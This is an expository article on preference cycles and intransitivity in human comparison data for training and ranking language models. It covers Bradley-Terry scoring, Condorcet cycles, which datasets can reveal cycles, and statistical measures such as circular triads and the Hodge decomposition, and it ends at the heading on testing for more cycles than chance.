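# Intransitive and cyclic preferences in human comparison data for language models

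## Comparison data, reward scores and what a preference cycle is

Developers of language models collect human judgments to train models and to rank finished ones. Usually, a person called a *rater* reads a prompt (the text a user types in) and two answers to it, then picks the better answer. A *comparison dataset* is a collection of these choices.

Raters may prefer answer A to answer B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no ranking of the three fits all their choices. Such a preference cycle violates *transitivity*, the rule that a preference for A over B and for B over C implies a preference for A over C. Toyoda (2026) notes in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that researchers have reported circular patterns in psychology and e-sports. These patterns matter for language models because the usual methods of training and ranking give each item a single number,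 which always puts the items in an order and so cannot represent a cycle.

### From judgments to a trained model

Language models are usually trained on comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate these examples. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs, which the researchers used to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting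 too far from the model trained in the first step. In this final step of RLHF, the raters' choices affect the language model only through the reward model's numbers.

Raters compare answers because comparing is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They give an example from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the second, longer answer, but that choice doesn't show whether accuracy, length or the caveat decided it.

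A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It still relies on one score per answer, but the score is implicit and depends on how much more probable the training has made that answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model that gives each answer one number is a *scalar reward model*. To learn from choices it needs a rule that turns two numbers into a probability, and RLHF normally uses the *Bradley-Terry model*. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

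$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equivalently, if $p$ is the probability that A beats B, then the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, equal $r_A - r_B$.

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.35 and B a score of 0.50. The formula converts the difference of 0.85 into a 70% chance that a rater prefers A. Training works in the opposite direction, from raters' choices to scores. If 14 of 20 raters chose A, the log-odds are $\ln(14/6) \approx 0.85$, so the scores must be about 0.85 apart to fit that pair well. For each pair, the training procedure computes the probability of the rater's choice under the current scores, then adjusts the scores to make that choice more probable. Adding ten to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

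*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess ratings. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Score differences add up along a chain, so the log-odds must too. The log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating C. This requirement is called *additivity*. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1955 argument by I. J. Good that derives the Bradley-Terry model from it. A short way to see the connection is to score each answer by its log-odds of beating one fixed answer, say C. Additivity then makes the log-odds of A beating B equal to the difference between their scores, so additivity and the Bradley-Terry model are equivalent assumptions.

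Additivity is useful because raters never see most of the pairs they could compare. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at odds of 3 to 2, the model predicts that A beats C at odds of 9 to 4, or 69% of the time, even if no one has compared A with C. The prediction may be wrong if additivity does not hold.

The formula also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. The gap in scores is the same whether 20 raters each choose A seven times in ten, or 14 raters always choose A and six always choose B. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the standard model as assuming homogeneous feedback, meaning that all raters share the same underlying preferences. In practice, the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

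### Twenty raters who disagree

Suppose now that 20 raters each rank three answers to one prompt. Their rankings fall into four groups.

| Ranking, best first | Raters | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 3 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 5 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 3 | B | C | C |
| Majority choice | 20 | A, by 14 to 6 | B, by 12 to 8 | C, by 11 to 9 |

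Each rater ranks the three answers consistently from best to worst. Yet 14 raters prefer A to B, 12 prefer B to C, and 11 prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a *majority cycle*, also called a Condorcet cycle.

The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although no single rater does, because each majority is made up of a different set of raters. The nine raters who rank the answers A, B, C are in the majority on the first two comparisons and in the minority on the third. The three who rank them B, C, A are in the minority only on A against B, and the five who rank them C, A, B are in the minority only on B against C. The last three raters are in just one majority, so nobody is in all three.

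The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, published this result, now called *Condorcet's paradox*, in a 1785 essay on majority decisions. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. In their simplest case, a third of the population ranks the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, so each majority is two-thirds. They also give a general test for three answers and consistent raters. The majorities form a cycle exactly when the share of raters who rank A above B, the share who rank B above C and the share who rank C above A are all above one half or all below it. For the 20 raters, these shares are 70%, 60% and 55%.

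The 20 raters also have no *Condorcet winner*, an answer that a majority prefers to every other answer, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. But with more than three answers, there can be both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues construct a case in which three answers form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth answer beats them with 53%, 52% and 51%. A developer can ignore that cycle when picking the best answer, but not when ranking all four. Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that any longer majority cycle contains a cycle of three if no pair ties, which is why three answers are enough for most of the theory.

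### Majority cycles, circular triads and failures of additivity

Unlike a majority cycle, which is a property of a group, a *circular triad* is a cycle in the recorded choices themselves, often those of one person. For example, a rater sees the three pairs separately and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, uses "circular triad" for any three choices of this form.

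The table above contains a majority cycle, but no rater's choices contain a circular triad. A dataset can also contain a circular triad without a majority cycle. If 19 raters rank the answers A, B, C and one rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then C beats A in only one comparison out of 20, and the majorities still rank the answers A, B, C. The distinction affects what a developer can do about the problem. Clearer instructions might help a rater who contradicts himself, but they would not resolve a majority cycle among 20 raters who made no mistake and want different things.

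Additivity can fail even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 55%. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority, and A is the Condorcet winner. But additivity requires A to beat C in 69% of comparisons, because the log-odds of the first two pairs add up to 0.81, while the observed 55% corresponds to only 0.20. A scalar model can still put the answers in the right order, but it must get at least one of the percentages wrong.

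Some statisticians also call this failure intransitivity. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) defines the intransitivity of a pair as the gap, in log-odds, between its true win rate and the rate under a Bradley-Terry model. Any nonzero gap counts, so data with win rates of 60%, 60% and 55% are intransitive even though every majority fits one ranking. Every majority cycle violates additivity, but most violations occur without a cycle, so anyone who reads that a dataset has "intransitive preferences" has to check which definition applies.

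Statisticians have names for conditions between these extremes. Each applies when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that A beat C at least half the time.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

A moderate version uses the smaller of the two rates as the threshold. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) states that the strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. The Bradley-Terry model implies all three. The weak condition is closest to the everyday idea of a ranking. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) formally describes it as ordinary transitivity applied to the relation "chosen at least half the time". If no pair is tied, the weak condition fails if and only if a majority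 cycle exists.

Four sets of win rates show that some of the conditions can hold while others fail. The top row gives the 20 raters' win rates, with C's 55% against A written as A's 45% against C.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority cycle | Weak | Strong | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 45% | yes | fails | fails | fails |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | no | holds | fails | fails |
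| 60% | 60% | 65% | no | holds | holds | fails |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | no | holds | holds | holds, up to rounding |

The rates in the third row rise along the chain, as one would expect, and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the Bradley-Terry model still does not fit them exactly. A poor Bradley-Terry fit is therefore weak evidence of a cycle.

### Answers to one prompt and whole models

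So far, A, B and C have stood for answers to a single prompt, which are the items a reward model scores. On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter prompts and compare two models' answers, the items are whole models, and each model receives one score for its performance over many prompts. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) also treats whole models as the items and assumes strong stochastic transitivity among them. Liu, Shi and Sun similarly distinguish standard ranking models, which compare a fixed collection of items with static scores, from RLHF, which compares newly generated answers whose scores depend on the prompt.

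Liu, Long and colleagues define the win rate between two models as the share of people who prefer the first model's answer, averaged over random draws of a prompt and one answer from each model. This averaging can create a cycle even when no single prompt has one. Suppose there are three models, X, Y and Z, and three equally common prompts on which all raters agree. They rank the models' answers X > Y > Z on the first prompt, Y > Z > X on the second, and Z > X > Y on the third. X then beats Y on two of the three prompts, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so the win rates form a cycle.

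Averaging can also hide cycles. Suppose that on one prompt X beats Y 70% of the time, Y beats Z 60% and Z beats X 55%, as in the table of 20 raters. On a second, equally common prompt, the cycle is reversed: Y beats X 55% of the time, Z beats Y 55% and X beats Z 60%. Averaged over both prompts, X beats Y 57.5% of the time, Y beats Z 52.5% and X beats Z 52.5%. The leaderboard ranks them X, Y, Z, even though the reward model's training data contain a cycle on every prompt. A developer therefore cannot infer from a transitive leaderboard that the training data have no cycles, or from a cycle among models that any single prompt has one.

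Someone who suspects cycles in a comparison dataset has several questions to settle. Does the dataset include the comparisons needed to reveal a cycle? If cycles appear, are there more than chance would produce, and how does their number compare with findings elsewhere? Do they come from pooling raters, prompts or standards of quality, or from individuals who contradict themselves? How do cycles affect a scalar reward model, and what alternatives does a developer have?

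## Checking whether a dataset can show cycles at all

Finding no cycles in a comparison dataset does not by itself show that the raters' preferences fit a ranking. Many widely used datasets could not have contained a cycle, either because they lack the necessary comparisons or because the question raters answered ruled cycles out.

### The judgments a cycle requires

To show a cycle on one prompt, a dataset needs at least three answers to that prompt and a judgment on each of the three pairs. If raters compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, some ranking fits whatever they choose. The other requirements depend on the kind of cycle:

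- A majority cycle requires several raters on each pair, ideally the same people on all three.
- A circular triad in one person's choices requires a rater who judges all three pairs separately. The rater should also judge them again later, because a single circle may come from one careless click.

The dataset must also record who made each choice. Three consistent raters can produce the two-to-one votes of Condorcet's paradox, as in an example from *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). Three inconsistent raters can produce the same votes if two of them choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the third makes the opposite choice each time.

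Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that usually at most one rater labels each comparison. If three people each judge a different pair of the same three responses and their choices form a cycle, none of them has contradicted themselves, and one vote per pair is little evidence of what the majority prefers. If an analyst drew one of the 20 raters from the earlier example at random for each pair, the three choices would form a cycle 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for three coin flips.

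### How the question can remove cycles

The rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT are an early example of data that cannot show a cycle within one person's ranking. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers form 84 sets of three, none of which can be circular. A contractor might have made circular choices if the pairs had appeared one at a time, but a ranking cannot record them. Rankings can still reveal majority cycles when several people rank the same answers, as the 20 raters did.

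Rating scales have the same effect on individuals. A rater who scores A at 80, B at 65 and C at 40 has also ranked them. Majority cycles can still be detected if the dataset includes each person's scores, but not if it includes only averages. Suppose each of the 20 raters gives three points to the best answer, two to the next and one to the worst. The averages are then 2.15 for A, 1.95 for C and 1.90 for B, which looks like an ordinary ranking.

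Asking raters only for the best of several answers reveals less about their preferences. A rater who picks A out of four answers places it above the other three but does not rank those three. Developers usually turn this choice into three pairs, with A as the winner of each. Adding more raters does not help if they all see the same answers. Among the 20 raters, nine would pick A as the best of three, three would pick B and eight would pick C.

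| Pair | Majority when raters judge the pair | Majority in pairs derived from first choices |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 14 to 6 | A, 9 to 3 |
| B and C | B, 12 to 8 | C, 8 to 3 |
| C and A | C, 11 to 9 | A, 9 to 8 |

The derived pairs reverse two of the three majorities, and the cycle disappears. This happens with any numbers. If $n_A$ raters pick A and $n_B$ pick B, the derived odds of A beating B are $n_A/n_B$. These odds multiply along a chain, since

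$$\frac{n_A}{n_B}\times\frac{n_B}{n_C}=\frac{n_A}{n_C},$$

so the log-odds add and the Bradley-Terry model fits the derived pairs perfectly, whatever the raters actually prefer. First choices can establish one thing about majorities: an answer that more than half the raters pick first is a Condorcet winner and so cannot be part of a majority cycle.

The simplest format is a single choice between two answers that appear nowhere else in the data. It cannot show a cycle because a cycle requires at least three answers.

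### What the main datasets can show

Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset uses this simplest format. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters, with one rater per prompt and no record of who made which choice. The dataset cannot show a cycle on any prompt, however many comparisons it contains.

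PRISM has more answers per prompt but still only one rater. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants wrote their own opening prompts and received up to four answers from different models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that participants did not see. In later turns, participants rated two answers from the model they had scored highest. The scores rank the answers each participant saw, so PRISM cannot show a cycle on a single prompt.

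PRISM can, however, show cycles among its 21 models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, derived 57,900 pairs from its roughly 27,200 turns. About 19,200 of those turns came after the first turn of a conversation and could supply at most one pair each, so at least 38,700 pairs came from opening turns. That is an average of about 184 for each of the 210 possible pairs of models.

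Raters in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta, picked the best of four answers. The usual practice is to pair the winner with each loser, and such pairs cannot reveal a majority cycle. Verhoeven and colleagues appear to have done this, since they obtained 137,000 pairs from 45,800 turns in one subset, or about three per turn. The dataset otherwise looks better suited to finding majority cycles, because it contains 233,319 comparisons and at least ten raters judged the same set of answers on 2,582 prompts. A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues has the same limit. In that survey, 15,000 people each picked the best of four answers to 20 of 60 prompts, which gives about 5,000 first choices per prompt.

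A preference cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, so Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and the preference data in HelpSteer3, which have only two answers per prompt, cannot show one. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that HelpSteer2 originally provided only mean scores from five raters and that a later update added the individual scores, which lets analysts study disagreement among raters. MultiPref also has several raters judge the same pair of answers, but it can show a majority cycle only if three of its pairs share a prompt and link the same three answers.

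The human votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, come closest to what an analyst needs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six models two at a time. Six models make 15 pairs, so the first turn has 1,200 combinations of question and pair. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,689 first-turn votes, or about 1.4 per combination. A triangle consists of the three pairs among three models on one question, and there are 1,600 possible triangles. If the votes were spread at random, about 43% of the triangles would have at least one vote on every pair, but only about eight triangles would have three or more on every pair. MT-Bench therefore provides little evidence about majorities on single questions, but pooling the questions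 gives about 113 first-turn votes per pair of models.

Chatbot Arena's releases are useful only for comparing models, because each visitor enters a new prompt and sees two answers. Its developers announced a release of 100,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, analyzed three later collections:

- 106,000 votes on 55 text models, or about 71 per pair of models.
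- 24,000 votes on 13 search systems, or about 308 per pair.
- 30,000 votes on 17 models that read images, or about 221 per pair.

These are averages, and some pairs may have far fewer votes. Individual visitors are also hard to track across votes, because voting requires no registration. A sample of 3,000 early votes studied by Zheng and colleagues came from 2,114 IP addresses.

| Dataset | What a rater gives | Raters per prompt | Cycles on a single prompt |
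|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Choice between two answers | 1 | None |
| PRISM | Scores for up to four answers | 1 | None |
| Community Alignment | Best of four answers | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | None |
| HelpSteer2 | Scores for two answers | 5 | None |
| HelpSteer3 | Preference between two answers | Several | None |
| MultiPref | Preference between two answers | Several | Majority cycles, if three pairs form a triangle |
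| MT-Bench human votes | Choice between two of six answers, or a tie | About 1.4 per pair in the first turn | Possible, but most pairs have too few votes |
| Chatbot Arena | Choice between two answers, or a tie | 1 | None |

### Ties and filtered disagreement

Many interfaces let raters declare a tie. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each of Tang and colleagues' three collections were draws. MT-Bench raters were asked to use the tie button sparingly and could skip up to five questions if they were unsure.

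Analysts often drop ties or count them as half a win for each side. Neither choice changes which answer has the majority. If eight raters prefer A, five prefer B and seven declare a tie, A's win rate is 61.5% if ties are dropped and 57.5% if they count as half-wins. But when each pair has only one vote, dropping a tie removes the pair and leaves every triangle that contains it incomplete. If 30–40% of votes were ties and occurred independently, only 22–34% of single-vote triangles would keep all three sides.

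Dropping ties also shifts the dataset toward harder and more subjective prompts. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, but were almost unrelated to the gap between the two models' ratings.

Breaking ties at random can create cycles. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C but sees no difference between A and C, a coin flip on that last pair produces a cycle half the time. Xiao and colleagues allow arbitrary tie-breaking to simplify their theory, but anyone counting cycles in real data should keep ties as a separate outcome.

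Removing comparisons on which raters disagree has the opposite effect. In a majority cycle of three answers, a consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three majorities. If the same consistent raters judge all three pairs, the average majority is at most two-thirds, so a filter that keeps only pairs with more than two-thirds agreement removes at least one pair from every such cycle. A weaker filter can also hide a cycle. With a 60% threshold, the 20 raters' data would keep A over B (70%) and B over C (60%) but lose C over A (55%). An analyst would then see a ranking with A at the top, although 11 of the 20 raters prefer C to A.

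Such filters may discard much real disagreement. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found raters disagreed on over 30% of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that simple error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Some datasets instead replace several votes with one majority label, which preserves the direction of a cycle but makes an 11-to-9 split look the same as a unanimous vote.

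Disagreement can also shrink during collection. When an MT-Bench rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning, and raters were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Analysts need to know whether a dataset's votes come from before or after such a step.

### A procedure for a new dataset

The following steps use a comparison graph, in which each answer is a point and a line joins two answers that raters have compared. If every pair is joined and each line has an arrow from winner to loser, mathematicians call the graph a *tournament*. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) uses this term for comparison data of this kind.

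1. **Build one graph per prompt.** Group the comparisons by prompt, match identical answers, and note whether each line comes from a direct choice, a ranking, individual ratings or a best-of-several choice. Set aside lines from best-of-several choices, because they can form triangles but not reveal cycles.
2. **Count the closed triangles.** Four answers with all six pairs compared contain four triangles. Also check for longer loops, since raters may have compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A but neither diagonal. The number of lines, minus the number of points, plus the number of separate pieces of the graph gives the number of independent loops. If it is zero, no cycle of any length can appear.
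3. **Count the raters on each line.** A triangle is only as informative about majorities as its least-judged side, so record the smallest of the three counts.
4. **Follow individual raters.** Count the triangles in which one person judged all three pairs separately, and how many of those judgments the person repeated. Leave out rankings and ratings here, because they cannot show circular triads.
5. **State what the data can answer.** Triangles with several raters on every side can test for majority cycles on a prompt, and triangles that one person judged in full can test for circular triads. If the prompts supply neither, rebuild the graph with whole models as points, as with Chatbot Arena, and limit any conclusion to models.

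### A design that would answer both questions

A developer could collect data on both kinds of cycle by changing how MT-Bench assigned its comparisons. For each of 100 prompts, the same 20 raters would judge every pair among three answers, with ties allowed. Each pair would appear on its own screen, mixed in with other prompts so that raters are less likely to remember their earlier choices. In a later session, the raters would judge every pair again with the left and right answers swapped. The developer would record each vote with the rater's identifier, the time and the position of the answers.

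The answers must also differ in ways that people care about, because raters cannot reveal a cycle that depends on a kind of answer they never see. Zhang and colleagues found that independent samples from language models tended to express similar values. Sets of four such answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, but this rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write all four together and give them diverse values.

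This design takes six judgments per rater per prompt, or 12,000 in all, about a twentieth of the number of comparisons in Community Alignment. Zheng and colleagues paid raters $20 for 20 questions, and at that rate the judgments would cost about $12,000. Twenty raters are enough to detect large majorities but not narrow ones, since a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 20 about 41% of the time. Distinguishing a 55% majority from an even split takes roughly 400 raters, so the same budget would cover only five prompts.

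## Counting cycles and telling them from chance

A dataset with enough closed triangles will almost always contain some cycles, because careless clicks and small samples produce them too. To interpret a count, an analyst has to know how many cycles would appear even if the raters' preferences fitted a ranking perfectly.

### Circular triads in one set of choices

The oldest measure dates from 1940, when the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith counted circular triads to judge how consistent a person's choices were. It requires one choice on every pair of $n$ items. If item $i$ wins $a_i$ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

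$$d = \frac{n(n-1)(2n-1)}{12} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2.$$

The formula works because every triple that isn't circular has exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with $a_i$ wins beats both others in $a_i(a_i-1)/2$ triples. Subtracting the sum of these counts over all items from the total number of triples gives the number of circular ones.

Suppose a rater compares five answers, which win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. The first term is 15 and the squared win counts add up to 24, so $d = 15 - 12 = 3$, meaning that three of the ten triples are circular.

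Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistency* is $\zeta = 1 - d/d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of circular triads. It ranges from 1, when there are no circular triads, to 0, when there are as many as possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives $d_{\max}$ as $n(n^2-1)/24$ for an odd number of items and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for an even number. For five items it is 5, so the rater's coefficient is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$.

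A coefficient of 0.4 is lower than the 0.5 that someone would average by flipping a coin for each of the ten pairs. Coin flips produce three or more circular triads 53% of the time and none 12% of the time. Five items are therefore too few to rule out coin flipping at the usual 5% level, even if the rater's choices contain no circular triad.

The coefficient also depends on the number of items. If 15% of triples are circular, the coefficient is 0.70 for five items and 0.46 for 30, so coefficients are comparable only between sets of the same size. The share of circular triples, $d$ divided by the number of triples, is easier to compare across sizes.

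A high coefficient doesn't show that a ranking is reliable. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge who put the items in a random order and answered every pair by that order would score a perfect 1, yet produce a different ranking each time. In addition to computing the coefficient, they recommend repeating the comparisons and measuring how well the resulting rankings agree. Their experiments used AI judges, not human raters.

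### Counting across prompts

A comparison dataset usually has many prompts with a few answers each. The simplest measure of cycles is the share of prompts with at least one. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *cycle incidence rate*. They draw an arrow from winner to loser for each pair, leave out ties, and check whether any path of arrows returns to its starting point. They applied the measure only to AI judges, and found cycles on 5–9% of prompts with four answers.

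This rate rises steeply with the number of answers, even if the judge is quite accurate. The table shows how often a prompt would contain a cycle if someone judged every pair once, either by flipping a coin or by following a true ranking with a 10% chance of error on each pair.

| Answers per prompt | Coin flips | 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 9% |
| 4 | 63% | 25% |
| 5 | 88% | 45% |
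| 8 | Over 99.9% | 88% |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran similar simulations with 8 to 12 items and found cycles in about 95% of trials at a 10% error rate, so they compared judges only on prompts with four answers.

A prompt with one circular triad adds as much to the cycle incidence rate as a prompt with dozens. To distinguish them, a third measure counts the fewest judgments that must be reversed to remove every cycle. In the example of five answers, suppose the choices follow the ranking A, B, C, D, E except that the rater prefers E to A. That choice creates all three circular triads, and reversing it removes them. The same win counts can also arise if instead C beats A, and C, D and E form a circle. There are still three circular triads, but removing them takes two reversals.

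Finding the smallest set of judgments to remove is computationally hard when there are many items. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a shortcut that builds a ranking step by step. An item that no remaining item beats goes to the front, and an item that beats no remaining item goes to the back. If there is neither, the item with the highest wins minus losses goes next. The judgments to remove are those that disagree with the finished ranking.

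In their simulations, 85% of the judgments removed this way were errors, compared with 20% of all judgments. But the simulations assumed that a true ranking existed and that all cycles came from random mistakes. If the raters' preferences really form a cycle, the procedure discards a correct judgment.

When several people judge each pair, it makes sense to count votes rather than pairs. The cycle among the 20 raters depends on the 11-to-9 majority for C over A. If one of the 11 switched to A, the pair would tie and the strict majority cycle would disappear.

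### Measuring how badly the win rates fit a ranking

The *strong-stochastic-transitivity deficit* uses the sizes of the majorities as well as their direction. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, first order the items by their average win rate against all the others. For each triple $i, j, k$ in that order, with $p_{ij}$ the rate at which $i$ beats $j$, the deficit is

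$$\max\bigl(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\bigr).$$

They then average over all triples. In the earlier example where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 55%, the deficit is 0.05.

This measure can miss a majority cycle. The 20 raters give A an average win rate of 57.5%, C 47.5% and B 45%, so the order is A, C, B. A beats C 45% of the time, C beats B 40% and A beats B 70%. Since 70% exceeds both other rates, the deficit is zero, even though majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An analyst with only three items should check the three orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, which here fall short of strong stochastic transitivity by 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30.

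The *Hodge decomposition* is the most informative of these measures. It splits the log-odds into a part that scores can produce and a cyclic component that they cannot. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced it to ranking problems. With three items and the same number of votes on each pair, it takes four steps:

1. **Convert the win rates to log-odds, following the loop.** For the 20 raters, A over B is $\ln(14/6) = 0.85$, B over C is $\ln(12/8) = 0.41$ and C over A is $\ln(11/9) = 0.20$.
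2. **Add them up.** The sum is 1.45. If scores had produced the log-odds, it would be $(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A) = 0$.
3. **Divide the sum equally among the pairs.** Each pair gets 0.48, and this is the cyclic component.
4. **Subtract it from the log-odds.** The remainders add up to zero, so some set of scores fits them exactly.

| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
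| A over B | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| C over A | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Sum, before rounding | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 |

Scores of 0.22 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.15 for B reproduce the middle column. Dividing the sum equally minimizes the sum of squares of the cyclic component, so the scores explain as much of the data as they can. The squares of the cyclic component add up to 0.70 and those of the original log-odds to 0.92, so the cyclic component accounts for 76% of the total.

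If some pairs have more votes than others, the analyst should weight pairs by their number of votes, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) does. Each pair's share of the discrepancy is then inversely proportional to its number of votes, so a pair with 10 votes gets ten times the share of a pair with 100. Unanimous votes need an adjustment because their log-odds are infinite. Xing adds half a win to each side, which turns 20 wins out of 20 into log-odds of 3.7.

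With more than three items, the analyst finds the scores by least-squares regression, and the cyclic component is what the scores don't explain. Jiang and colleagues divide this component into a *curl* part, which comes from triangles, and a *harmonic* part, which comes from longer loops that can't be filled in with compared triangles. In their six-item example, every compared triangle is consistent but the loop through all six items is not. The harmonic part is zero when raters have compared every pair.

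The division can also indicate how much of a ranking to trust. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the curl part is large and the harmonic part is small, the ranking is reliable for widely separated items but not for closely ranked ones. For example, diners' combined preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas may form a cycle, even though nearly all diners prefer caviar or truffles to any of the three.

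Counting circular triads is a cruder version of the same calculation. If each pair counts as +1 or −1 instead of its log-odds, the sum around a triangle is 3 or −3 for a circular triad and 1 or −1 otherwise. Keeping the log-odds preserves the difference between a 51% majority and a 95% majority.

The cyclic component measures how far the log-odds depart from additivity, so it can be large even when there is no majority cycle. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time, the cyclic component accounts for 34% of the sum of squared log-odds.

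### How many cycles chance produces

If coin flips decided all three comparisons in a triple, two of the eight possible results would be circular, so one triple in four would be circular on average. A share below one in four doesn't prove that a ranking exists, and even a share well above zero can occur without true cycles.

Consider a population that fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70%, and A therefore beats C 84.5%. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, the chance of a circular triple is

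$$0.70\times0.70\times0.155 + 0.30\times0.30\times0.845 \approx 0.15.$$

A dataset of 1,000 such prompts would contain about 150 circular triples, although the population has no cycle on any of them. Taking the majority of three votes per pair reduces the share from about 15% to about 8%, and nine votes reduce it to 1.5%.

The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. In the Bradley-Terry population, the cycle A-B-C-A and its reverse are equally likely, at 7.6% each. Drawing one of the 20 raters at random for each pair produces the first cycle 23.1% of the time and its reverse 5.4%. The ratio, 4.3, equals $e^{1.45}$, where 1.45 is the sum of the log-odds around the cycle. This comparison requires the same three items to recur many times, as models do on a leaderboard, so it doesn't work if each triple of answers appears once.

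Chance could also explain the majority cycle among the 20 raters. If the population were evenly split between A and C, at least 11 of 20 raters would still prefer C 41% of the time, as mentioned earlier. Under the same assumption for the other pairs, at least 12 would prefer B to C 25% of the time, and at least 14 would prefer A to B 6% of the time. A cycle in the population requires all three majorities to exist there, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for the weakest majority, which is too weak here to establish a cycle.

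Establishing it would take many more votes on C against A. If the true rate is 55%, an analyst needs about 780 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the majority with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 400 or so raters suggested earlier would give only about an even chance. Larger majorities require far fewer votes, about 190 for 60% and about 47 for 70%.

### Testing for more cycles than chance

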